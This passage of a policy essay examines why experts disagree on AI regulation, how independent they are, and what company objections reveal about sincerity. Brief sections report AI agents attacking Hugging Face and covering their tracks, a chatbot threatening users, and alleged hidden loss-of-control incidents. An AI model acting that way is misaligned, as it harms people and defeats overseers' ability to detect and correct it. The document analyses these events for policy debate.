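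They expect AI to affect the economy slowly, because companies need time to build products and reorganise work. An attacker can use a new model without reorganising a company first, so this delay doesn't protect anyone from misuse, as they acknowledge in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Their optimism about misuse depends instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

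*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The research group expects much faster progress than they do, and it rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly, that society can set aside speculative risks, and that controlling AI systems is enough without alignment (getting them to want what people want). In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) devote a section to why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid progress.

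Differences like these also appear among ordinary AI researchers. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. Opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could always switch it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. The other expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

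In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. So two experts who both take the risk seriously may still disagree widely about how large it is.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research, but the evidence for this is weak. People who knew more about instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation of -0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People may also have read about safety because they were already worried.

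Field also tested whether reading a short passage would change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the news story. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so the test could easily have missed a small effect. People's views of the future are also hard to change in under five minutes.

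The timing of severe harm is a question of fact. It would help to know whether small, visible failures come well before large ones, since society could then respond to the warnings. But evidence can't settle how much worse a permanent loss is than a temporary one. Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent every future life, which is a moral judgement.

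### Whether a regulator can do the job

The scholars who most doubt regulators don't always want less regulation. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a Delphi study designed to bring out disagreements rather than produce a consensus. The 29 participants, who answered in 2024, were mainly European officials, academics and think-tank staff, with very few from industry.

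About four in five of the panel thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, but 80% opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. When asked what would keep the EU's AI Act from going out of date, the panel's top answer was enough money and staff for the authorities enforcing it, which 84% considered important. The panel put less weight on how the law defines AI or sorts its risks. One participant wrote that "regulation will not solve anything on its own" and called for very competent authorities.

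These experts think government is too weak and want to strengthen it. Others, such as Dean Ball, would instead give more of the work to private bodies. The two groups can agree about how capable today's agencies are and still disagree about how much a bigger budget would help.

Doubts about government competence also complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call for better security for hospitals, schools and power grids, and for screening of synthetic DNA orders. This would require money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and they admit that the federal government isn't known for doing this well. Blocking a model may take only one decision by the president. If the government is as weak as they think, a crude restriction might be the only protection it can deliver. They reply that restrictions would gain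 a few months at most, because others soon catch up with the leading models, and that society would then be badly exposed if it hadn't prepared.

This belief is almost entirely factual, and probably the easiest of the four to test. An agency could show its competence by finding dangerous faults that a developer's staff had missed, by deciding within weeks, and by ruling against a large company when the evidence required it. If its senior officials regularly left for jobs at the companies they had supervised, there would be reason to fear capture. The belief can also be true in one country and false in another, so an expert could consistently support licensing in Britain and oppose it in the United States.

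### How much evidence should come first

Governor Newsom and several members of Congress opposed SB 1047 partly because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed. In 2024, seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, argued more carefully for evidence, saying that policymakers should meet a high standard of proof before adopting "highly committal" policies.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed because companies hold much of the relevant information and don't have to publish it. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. (California's allegation that OpenAI kept quiet about most of its loss-of-control incidents would be a more serious example if the court accepts it.) Some harms are also hard to measure, and a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger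 flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

Their historical argument is less convincing. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies did call for more research to delay regulation, which shows that such calls can be dishonest. But by the mid-1960s doctors had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the worst harms in the AI debate haven't happened. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had company ties that their article didn't disclose. That justifies more scepticism about the article but doesn't refute it.

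Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation limits how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

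A simplified example shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that frontier models carry a 1% yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and a 90% chance they carry none. A strict rule would prevent the disaster but cost $2 billion a year. Its expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, so it isn't worth adopting yet.

Suppose a reporting rule costing $50 million would reveal within a year whether the danger is real. If it is, the strict rule would bring $10 billion of benefit a year for $2 billion, a net gain of $8 billion. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, so the information is worth $800 million on average for each year the government can act on it. Waiting without the reporting rule would save $50 million, but the government might learn nothing. Real reports would be much less conclusive, but they wouldn't have to be very informative to be worth $50 million.

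An expert who fears a larger disaster can also reasonably accept weaker evidence for the strict rule. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the rule's expected benefit rises to $10 billion a year, and the government should adopt it immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 10% figure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because nobody has similar past events or a precise model to derive them from. This objection is much stronger against the strict rule than against reporting. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the strict rule is worth its cost only if the chance that models are dangerous is above 20%. The reporting rule can pay for itself in a single year if the chance is above about 0.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor also support policies that gather evidence.

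The seventeen researchers also wanted a registry, incident reporting and evaluations, though Casper and colleagues complain that the researchers didn't specify what regulators should do. The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about whether the law should require companies to produce evidence now.

Whether evidence would emerge without a rule is a factual question, and the incident reports that California and New York now require should help answer it. The case for process rules will be weaker if those reports mostly contain what journalists have already found. How much proof to demand before making a rule is partly a value judgement, because it depends on whether someone would rather risk a needless rule or an avoidable disaster.

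### Whether researchers could settle the facts together

Bommasani argued in 2025 that AI policy has plenty of research and some good summaries of it, but no established way for scientists to work out what they agree on. He proposed that NeurIPS take this on. His two main examples were the lack of agreement about compute thresholds and the AI Act's requirement that companies test models using "state of the art" methods, when researchers haven't agreed which methods those are.

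Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Governments and organisations nominate experts, who meet repeatedly in working groups and try to reach agreement by argument rather than by vote. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent in their report. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. He suggests that NeurIPS start with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys before and after.

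This could help with compute thresholds. Researchers could agree on how well training compute predicts dangerous abilities, for instance, even if they disagreed about what laws should follow from it. It would probably help less with catastrophic risk. Bommasani acknowledges that the IPCC's search for consensus may have led it to play down extreme outcomes, and that extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most.

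NeurIPS may also be the wrong group for that question. Most of the people Field invited were NeurIPS authors, and 63% of the respondents had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". A NeurIPS consensus on loss of control could largely reflect the views of people who haven't studied it. The conference also depends heavily on industry money, though Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage that.

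He deliberately leaves out questions that depend on broader ideology, such as whether regulating AI now is good. *AI as Normal Technology* is more pessimistic and predicts that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus even about the risks.

### Whether concentrated power is a leading danger

Ojanen and colleagues asked participants to choose up to three risks to democratic societies that they considered most prominent. Of the 22 participants, 12 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, and only 5 chose the safety and security of advanced AI. Participants rated the overall size of AI's risks similarly, but in their comments some worried about harm to society in the near future and others about human survival.

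The same panel was divided on severely restricting larger and more capable models for safety reasons. Ten of 21 considered this desirable, 5 considered it undesirable, and 6 were neutral. Eleven of 19 agreed that the EU should regulate chips and computing power directly, and 4 disagreed. The researchers classed this second result as no consensus, but it would have passed their 60% cutoff if one more person had agreed.

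Experts who fear concentrated power can favour opposite policies, depending on whose power they fear. The European panel worried mostly about large American companies and strongly supported tougher competition law and public investment in AI infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about companies and also about governments deciding who may build AI. They group licences with export controls and bans on open models under the name "nonproliferation", meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands.

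This makes compromise difficult. Having only a few developers makes it easier to watch them all, which helps if AI could escape human control, but it makes things worse if the main danger is people using AI to gain power over others. Publishing model weights has the reverse effects. An expert who is unsure which danger is greater can't avoid the problem by choosing a moderately strict licence, because it might do some harm either way. Both camps can support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their later essay that the federal government had yet to take concrete action even on these.

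Whether licensing would reduce competition is a factual question. Researchers could count how many new companies reach the frontier under an approval rule, and check whether officials approve models from politically friendly companies faster. But how much freedom to give up for safety is a question of values. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

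They say this principle, not money, motivated many of the scholars who opposed SB 1047, although some other opponents were companies protecting themselves. If they are right, a higher estimate of the danger wouldn't have won those scholars over without evidence strong enough to convince nearly everyone.

### Whether the summer of 2026 changed anyone's mind

The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents changed Kapoor and Narayanan's minds on several points of fact. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. In 2025 they had argued that advances in finding software flaws tend to favour defenders.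 They now consider it plausible that AI will upset that balance, and think the possibility calls for urgent action.

Their policy views changed less. In 2025 they preferred liability to rules based on predicted risks, but warned that liability could discourage innovation. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and to set standards for how those companies govern themselves. They still prefer defending against specific dangers to treating every rogue agent as a potential catastrophe.

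Others mostly fitted the incidents into what they already believed. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, AI safety researchers largely saw a failure of alignment that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning, while security specialists largely saw companies neglecting ordinary precautions. The expert surveys described so far all predate the incidents, so they can't show how many people changed their minds. At a Harvard Law School forum in November, scholars were still discussing what the attack means for government, according to Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026).

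The attack was poor evidence for choosing between the two main views because it fits both. Kapoor and Narayanan count it in their favour that the agents covered their tracks badly and people noticed them long before they could do serious harm, but someone who expects loss of control would also expect early attempts to be clumsy. Later incidents could be more informative. If investigators keep catching agents early as the models improve, the case for gradual change gets stronger, but it would be much weaker if they discovered an attack that capable agents had hidden for months.

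## How independent the independent experts are

The benchmark argument compares companies with experts who have no stake in the outcome, but such experts are hard to find in AI. Companies employ many of the leading specialists and fund much of the research. They also control the data that outsiders need to study their products, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out. A very strict test of independence could exclude most of the people who understand frontier models, while a very loose one would let companies cite people they employ or fund as independent experts.

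### How an expert can acquire a stake

Seven kinds of tie can compromise an expert's independence:

- a job at an AI developer
- shares or share options, which people sometimes keep after they leave
- paid consultancy, including contract research and legal work
- research grants, free computing or special access to models, any of which a company can decline to renew
- money from a donor who has strong views about AI or owns part of an AI company
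- the hope of a later job at a developer
- an organisation's interest in its own remedy, since auditing bodies gain from audit mandates and tort scholars get more attention when lawmakers turn to torts

These ties don't all push in the same direction. Someone who owns shares in a developer has a reason to prefer light rules, or strict ones that mainly burden rivals. A campaign group that raises money by warning about AI has a reason to prefer strict rules.

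A tie also doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. People often join an auditing institute because they already think audits work, so their support for audits is weak evidence that the job influenced them. Doubts that an expert's professional interests wouldn't predict are more informative. For example, Miles Brundage and his colleagues at an auditing institute stopped short of recommending an immediate audit mandate, and the tort scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan thinks tort liability is in some respects perverse.

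### What the papers and surveys disclose

The 2023 paper that made the best-known early case for licensing had 24 contributors. Eight listed an AI developer among their affiliations. Four of these listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A ninth contributor did the work as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anderljung and colleagues state that neither the contributors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim. But OpenAI was publicly advocating licences that year, so the paper can't serve as independent support for its position.

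About half the respondents to Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey of safety practices worked at AGI labs. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 were at Google DeepMind, one was at Anthropic, and two were at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work.

The 2024 survey of risk-reduction measures has six authors, and three of them, including the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. This is a reason to check whether the recommendations follow from the 76 respondents' answers, though it doesn't make the answers unreliable. The recommendations go somewhat further than the answers. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to mandate audits and incident reporting, but respondents rated how effective the measures would be, not whether they supported adopting them. Researchers with no connection to a campaign might have made the same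 recommendations.

Open Philanthropy commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which 107 of 229 people answered in late 2022. It asked how respondents would feel about money going to each of 53 goals. This was a useful question for a foundation, but some respondents may have been working on those goals or hoping for grants. Readers have to request the results, although Rethink Priorities expected to approve every request.

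These disclosures mostly concern employers. The acknowledgements in the 2023 and 2024 survey papers, and in the later survey on thresholds, thank reviewers and participants but don't name a funder. None of the three papers reports whether respondents had shares, consulting income or grants. An accurate job category can also hide a financial tie to companies. *Regulating Reality* (2025) was written by an employee of Partnership on AI, a non-profit that gets some of its money from companies. Its author discloses both facts and explains that the companies' main contributions aren't earmarked for particular projects. A colleague answering a survey could truthfully tick "civil society", and readers wouldn't learn who the employer was or that companies helped fund it.

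### What money does to conclusions

The best evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. The effect is large enough to matter, but most favourable sponsored studies would probably have been favourable without company sponsorship.

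Part of the difference could be because companies sponsor trials of their most promising products. Cochrane attributes the difference to bias, and found that the usual checks on a study's methods didn't explain it. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of those checks, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment). So a reader can't rule out a sponsor's influence just because a study's methods look sound.

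The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. This is worrying for AI policy, where a paper is often mostly interpretation and has no trial result to check the interpretation against.

Other fields show similar patterns. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. It also cites a study of medical trials in which researchers' personal financial ties to a company were associated with more positive results. If the same is true in AI, checking who funded a paper isn't enough, because its authors may have other income from the industry.

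Company money is common in AI research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, and argued that both industries used it to influence research questions and find receptive academics. According to Casper and colleagues' summary, they also found that a large majority of the computer science faculty they studied had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. This shows how widespread the ties are, but not how much they affect anyone's opinion of a licensing bill. The comparison with tobacco also has limits, because an AI company may fund a professor just to get better software.

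*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that papers funded by big tech companies are cited more than others and are more insular. If survey organisers use citations to find experts, they may therefore unintentionally favour people with industry funding.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal rules and requests for information related to AI. It cites work, including a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, warning that AI companies could capture their regulators, partly because officials depend on technical expertise that the companies are often best placed to supply. In comments of equal length, however, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. If companies were using public comments to capture regulators in this way, one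 would expect them to submit the most evidence. Companies may still have more influence through lobbying and the media, which the study didn't measure.

Like companies, organisations without a commercial stake promoted their own work to officials. More than half of the 779 commenters in that analysis cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups or coalitions. Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for businesses, according to a table by Tran and colleagues, although their text says at one point that businesses refer to their own research most often. The gap is partly what one would expect, because universities produce more research.

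None of these studies measures whether funding changes what AI policy experts conclude. The medical evidence makes it reasonable to expect some effect, but nobody can estimate its size yet.

### Who counts as an expert

Surveys would have a problem even if no money were involved, because the organisers decide whom to ask. Suppose 1,000 experts are evenly split over a rule, and the organisers happen to know 30% of its supporters but only 10% of its opponents. If they invite everyone they know, they will invite 150 supporters and 50 opponents, and the survey will show 75% support even if everyone answers honestly.

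Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their 2023 invitation list was probably biased towards people they knew. It also favoured people with a record of work on AGI safety, which a researcher who thinks AGI is a distraction is unlikely to have. They suggest that later surveys include specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Rethink Priorities was more explicit that it invited people it thought knew about "longtermist" AI governance, meaning work motivated by concern for the very long-term future. Its results can show what that community wanted, but they don't generalise to all AI experts.

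Uuk and colleagues found participants partly through professional networks and recommendations from peers. Based on the percentages in the paper, about 6 of the 52 people invited from industry completed the survey (12%), compared with about 30 of the 103 from non-profits (29%). The low response from industry makes the sample more independent of it, but Uuk and colleagues note that the experts most worried about AI may also have been the most eager to reply.

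Organisers also choose the questions. At a conference held by an AI safety research centre, 15 people rated an early list of 37 measures, which the researchers then refined to the 27 in the 2024 survey. The later survey on thresholds did not directly ask whether they are a good idea, and its authors concede that this may have made thresholds seem desirable.

These choices probably made experts look more united behind safety rules than they are, at least in the surveys that drew heavily on the AI safety community. Companies can fairly point this out, but they can't assume the missing experts would have agreed with them.

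### Why fifty experts may not be fifty witnesses

Ten people who read the same newspaper don't provide ten separate confirmations of its front page. In the same way, experts who share teachers, funders and online forums may share each other's mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters:

Effective number of witnesses = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 50 / 5.9, or about 8.5. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 3. Adding people from the same circle hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 when the correlation is 0.1.

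Nobody has measured this correlation for AI policy, but the overlap in names across the papers suggests it isn't zero. Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung each helped write the 2023 survey and the 2023 licensing paper. Of the survey's 33 named respondents, 7 also contributed to the licensing paper and another 7 gave feedback on it. Citing the survey and the paper as separate sources therefore counts some of the same people twice.

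The Centre for the Governance of AI has been especially prominent. Its staff led the licensing paper, the 2023 survey and the thresholds survey, and one of them co-wrote the 2024 survey. Lennart Heim, who was at the centre in 2023, co-wrote the main defence of compute thresholds and then answered the thresholds survey. None of this is improper. The field is small, and the people who know most about a subject tend to write about it, review each other's drafts and answer surveys.

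The surveys also seem to share fairly few respondents. Only eight people appear on more than one of the published respondent lists for the 2023, 2024 and thresholds surveys. The true number could be higher, since about two-thirds of the participants in the thresholds survey remained anonymous.

The same caution applies to critics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who opposed licensing, usually write together, so if a company cites three of their essays, those are closer to one dissenting opinion than to three separate ones. Shared beliefs can still be correct, and experts who have all read the same good experiment should agree about it.

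Agreement between experts is stronger evidence when they read different things. Tran and colleagues cite research which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned groups. A left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank both described the government's 2026 review of new models as licensing in all but name, and their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two think tanks on the same side would have been.

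### Which ties should exclude someone

A workable standard should exclude people who would gain or lose directly from the rule in question and require everyone else to disclose their ties. The table applies this standard to the comparison group, the experts with whom a company is compared.

| Tie | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Current job, shares, options or paid consultancy at an AI developer | Exclude | The rule could change the person's income or wealth |
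| A developer's grant for the work in question | Exclude that work | The sponsor has an interest in what it concludes |
| Job at an organisation that sells or campaigns for a remedy | Exclude on that remedy only | An auditor can still be independent about compute thresholds |
| Later job at a developer | Exclude work done after job talks began, and disclose the move for earlier work | Most people can't know years ahead where they will work |
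| Past job at a developer, with no shares left | Disclose | The person may keep old loyalties, but also knows how developers work |
| Other company grants, computing credits or model access | Disclose, with amounts and dates | Excluding everyone who has had them would remove too many computer scientists |
| Money from a foundation or private donor | Disclose, with any known holdings in AI companies | The donor's views may matter, but the expert doesn't profit from the rule |
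| An academic's attachment to a favourite remedy | Disclose past work on it | Nearly every scholar has one |

A stricter rule would exclude anyone who had ever taken money from a technology company. If Abdalla and Abdalla are right about how common such money is, this rule would remove most of the computer scientists from the comparison group and leave mostly lawyers, economists and philosophers. They might be freer from industry influence but less able to judge whether an audit can detect a dangerous model.

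The standard in the table would remove at least 9 of the 24 contributors to the 2023 licensing paper and 25 of the 51 respondents to the 2023 survey. The academics and civil society respondents in that survey also agreed with most of the proposed safety practices, so the support didn't come only from lab staff. In the 2024 survey, excluding everyone from industry would still leave about 70 of the 76 respondents. Undisclosed shares and consultancies could reduce the number of independent experts in all three groups.

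A disclosure has to identify both the author and the company for readers to judge whether that author had a stake in a particular rule. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the seventeen researchers' 2024 article on standards of proof, later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations. According to Casper and colleagues, the note didn't identify those authors or the companies involved.

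## What expert disagreement can and cannot show about a company's sincerity

A survey of experts with no ties to the industry would show how often disinterested people object to a rule. To judge whether a company that objects is sincere, we also need to estimate how often a company that cared only about its profits would object. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, combines the two estimates. With plausible numbers, a company that objects is more likely to be sincere when experts disagree about the rule than when they agree on it, but in both cases the objection makes sincerity less likely than it was before the company objected.

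### What a single objection shows

In a hypothetical industry, 1,000 companies are sincere, meaning they object only to rules they would oppose even if the rules cost them nothing, and 1,000 are strategic, meaning they object to protect their profits. Lawmakers propose a costly rule that 40% of independent experts oppose. If sincere companies divide the way the experts do, 400 of them object. If 950 of the strategic companies also object, about 30% of the 1,350 objecting companies are sincere.

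If only 5% of experts oppose the rule, 50 sincere companies object alongside the same 950 strategic ones. Then only 5% of the objectors are sincere. (All these figures are assumptions, and so are those in the examples below. Nobody has measured how often strategic companies object.)

The split among experts raises the chance that an objecting company is sincere from 5% to 30%, which is still below the 50% chance before the company said anything. A company can therefore point to the experts on its side to show that its objection should hurt its credibility less, but this doesn't show that the objection is sincere.

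The general formula is:

Chance of sincerity after an objection = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × t)

Here p is the probability, before the company objects, that it is sincere, s is the probability that a sincere company would object, and t is the probability that a strategic company would object. The table keeps t at 95% and varies p and s.

| Share of experts who object (s) | Starting chance 20% | Starting chance 50% | Starting chance 80% |
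|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 80% | 17% | 46% | 77% |

A person's initial estimate of the chance that a company is sincere matters about as much as the experts' views. Two people could accept the same survey, in which 40% of experts object, and one could put that chance at 10% and the other at 63% because they trusted the company to different degrees beforehand.

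A company's objection is evidence against its sincerity because accepting the rule would have been evidence for it. In the first example, 600 sincere companies and 50 strategic ones accept the rule, so about 92% of those that accept it are sincere. This assumes that a company gives something up by accepting the rule. A strategic company might endorse a bill it expects to fail.

### Who gains from the rule

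The 95% figure for strategic companies makes sense only if the rule would hurt them, and some rules help the companies they regulate. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle wrote that as a government economist he had expected industry to oppose costly rules. He found instead that its representatives sometimes worried he would get rid of the rules, which can protect established companies from competitors and new technology.

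His title refers to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on principle, and bootleggers support them because closing legal sellers removes their competition. The bootleggers don't have to argue for the laws in public because the Baptists have made a respectable case for them.

Principled people and companies can oppose the same law for different reasons. For example, scholars who fear concentrated power may fight a licensing bill alongside a company that wants to avoid the paperwork. The scholars' sincerity isn't evidence about the company's motives, and they are no less credible because the company is acting out of self-interest.

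Yandle's theory also means that an objection can sometimes be evidence of a company's sincerity. Suppose a licence would keep out a large company's rivals, so only 30% of strategic companies in its position would object. If 40% of experts object and the starting chance of sincerity is 50%, an objection raises it to 57%. Before applying the formula, one has to work out how the rule would affect this particular company and its competitors.

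The assumption that sincere companies object to rules as often as independent experts do is also doubtful. People who want heavy restrictions on AI are less likely to start AI companies, so sincere companies may object more often. If 60% of sincere companies would object to a rule that 40% of experts oppose, the chance that an objecting company is sincere is 39% rather than 30%. A company could also know about real costs that outsiders can't see. But if it can explain any disagreement with the experts this way, their views no longer provide a benchmark for its sincerity.

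### What a pattern of objections shows

A company's positions on several points can reveal more about its sincerity than a single objection can. Suppose a bill leaves five design points open, the experts are evenly split on each, and a company takes the cheaper side every time. If a sincere company's opinions on the five points were independent, like coin tosses, it would do this about 3% of the time (0.5^5). A strategic company that takes the cheaper side of each point 95% of the time would do it about 77% of the time (0.95^5). If the company was equally likely to be sincere or strategic at the outset, the chance that it is sincere falls to about 4%. After only one such objection, the chance would be 34%.

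But sincere opinions also come in bundles. Ball, for example, distrusts a central AI regulator partly because AI companies or other groups might capture it. AI could threaten the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, and they could press the regulator to protect them. Someone who believes this has one reason to oppose licences, government testers and a government power to block models, so the three objections aren't three separate pieces of evidence about motive.

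The effect is large. Suppose half the experts distrust regulators and take the cheaper side of each question 90% of the time, while the other half trust regulators and take it 10% of the time. Experts still split evenly on every question. But half of sincere companies also distrust regulators, and each of those has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of taking the cheaper side on all five questions, so a sincere company now has about a 30% chance of doing so. The chance that the company is sincere is then about 28%, not much below the 34% after a single objection.

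Goldman (2001) explains the general principle in *Experts*, a philosophy paper about how laypeople should choose between rival experts. When a follower repeats his guru's claim, his agreement is extra evidence only if he would have been more likely to agree when the claim was true than when it was false. If he would have agreed either way, his agreement adds no evidence.

Similarly, a company's second objection is new evidence about its motives only to the extent that sincere and strategic companies differ in how likely they are to object again. In the bundle example, a sincere company that has objected once has an 82% chance of objecting again, and a strategic company has a 95% chance. Because these probabilities are close, the second objection adds little evidence about whether the company is sincere.

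A company can't use this reply for every set of objections, because a real bundle of views also predicts what its holder will support. People who distrust regulators, for example, have a reason to prefer lawsuits. Suppose one of the five points is strict liability, and only 30% of the experts who distrust regulators oppose it, compared with 70% of the rest. A sincere company would then take the cheaper side on all five points about 10% of the time, and the chance that a company that does so is sincere drops from 28% to 11%.

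Opposing liability doesn't prove bad faith either, because some people sincerely distrust courts as well as regulators. But a company that bases its other objections on officials' lack of expertise needs a different explanation for opposing liability. The more separate explanations it needs, the less its objections look like a consistent view and the more they look like opposition to whatever costs it money.

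### What costless statements can reveal

Lawmakers often rely on companies for technical knowledge, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant technology companies that supply it have their own interests.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a source with private information who sends a message to someone whose decision will affect them both. The message affects them only through that decision. It can be more informative when the two want more similar things.

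For example, suppose a company knows how much an audit rule would disrupt useful research, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants to set a level of leniency equal to the disruption, but the company always wants 10 points more. If the regulator believed the company's exact figure, the company would add 10 to the truth. If the regulator subtracted 10 to compensate, the company would add 20, and so on, so the regulator can't rely on exact figures.

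But the company can still credibly say whether the disruption is above or below 30. The regulator responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for a low report and 65 for a high one. If the true figure is 20, the company wants 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the true figure is 50, it wants 60, which is closer to 65, so it reports "high". Only a company at exactly 30 has no preference, because it wants 40, which is 25 points from each response.

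This follows a standard version of the model in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024). The bigger the conflict of interest, the vaguer the messages have to be. If the company wanted 25 points more leniency instead of 10, nothing it said about the disruption would be informative.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a more extreme example. If a job applicant wants the better-paid job whether or not she can do it, the employer learns nothing from her claim to have high ability. Similarly, if a company would oppose any expensive audit rule, its claim that a particular rule is unworkable is uninformative. However, Farrell and Rabin also say that costless talk can be informative. AI companies don't want their models to cause a disaster, and they don't want to spend money on tests that find nothing. Their statements can be informative on questions where those interests match the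 public's.

Regulators can sometimes learn more by asking a company to compare two rules. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who gains the same amount whichever of two products a customer buys. The seller can't credibly say that both are excellent but can credibly say which is better. This honest comparison raises the seller's chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A regulator could similarly ask a company which of two equally expensive audits would catch more of the dangerous models. This works only if the costs are equal, and Wolitzky notes that even small private preferences might distort the answer.

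A company can also offer evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts costless talk with models of verifiable information, in which people can withhold facts but can't lie about them. Records showing how many weeks each past audit delayed a release would be much better evidence than a statement that audits cause delays. The regulator would still need to ask for all the records, since the company could otherwise hand over only the slowest cases.

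If lawmakers took every objection as proof of greed and dishonesty, a company that noticed a dangerous flaw in a safety bill could have a reason to keep quiet. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, analyses an honest adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but fears looking biased. The adviser may hide her real opinion to protect her reputation, and if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information at all. AI companies don't want exactly what lawmakers want, so the model doesn't describe them fully.

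### Choosing, amplifying and funding doubt

Independent scholars have already published good arguments against each of the four instruments, so a strategic company doesn't need to invent its own. It could oppose licensing because current tests are weak, mandatory audits because there are too few auditors, liability because a bankrupt company can't pay full damages, and compute thresholds because efficiency gains let developers build capable models with less compute. It would then have opposed all four while relying largely on people who want some form of regulation.

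For this reason, a list of experts who agree with a company is poor evidence of the company's sincerity. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to study how much damage selective quotation can do. Simulated scientists share results about two options, such as an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works slightly more often. A propagandist sees all the results but shows policymakers only those in which the new treatment happened to do badly. The policymakers also hear directly from some of the scientists.

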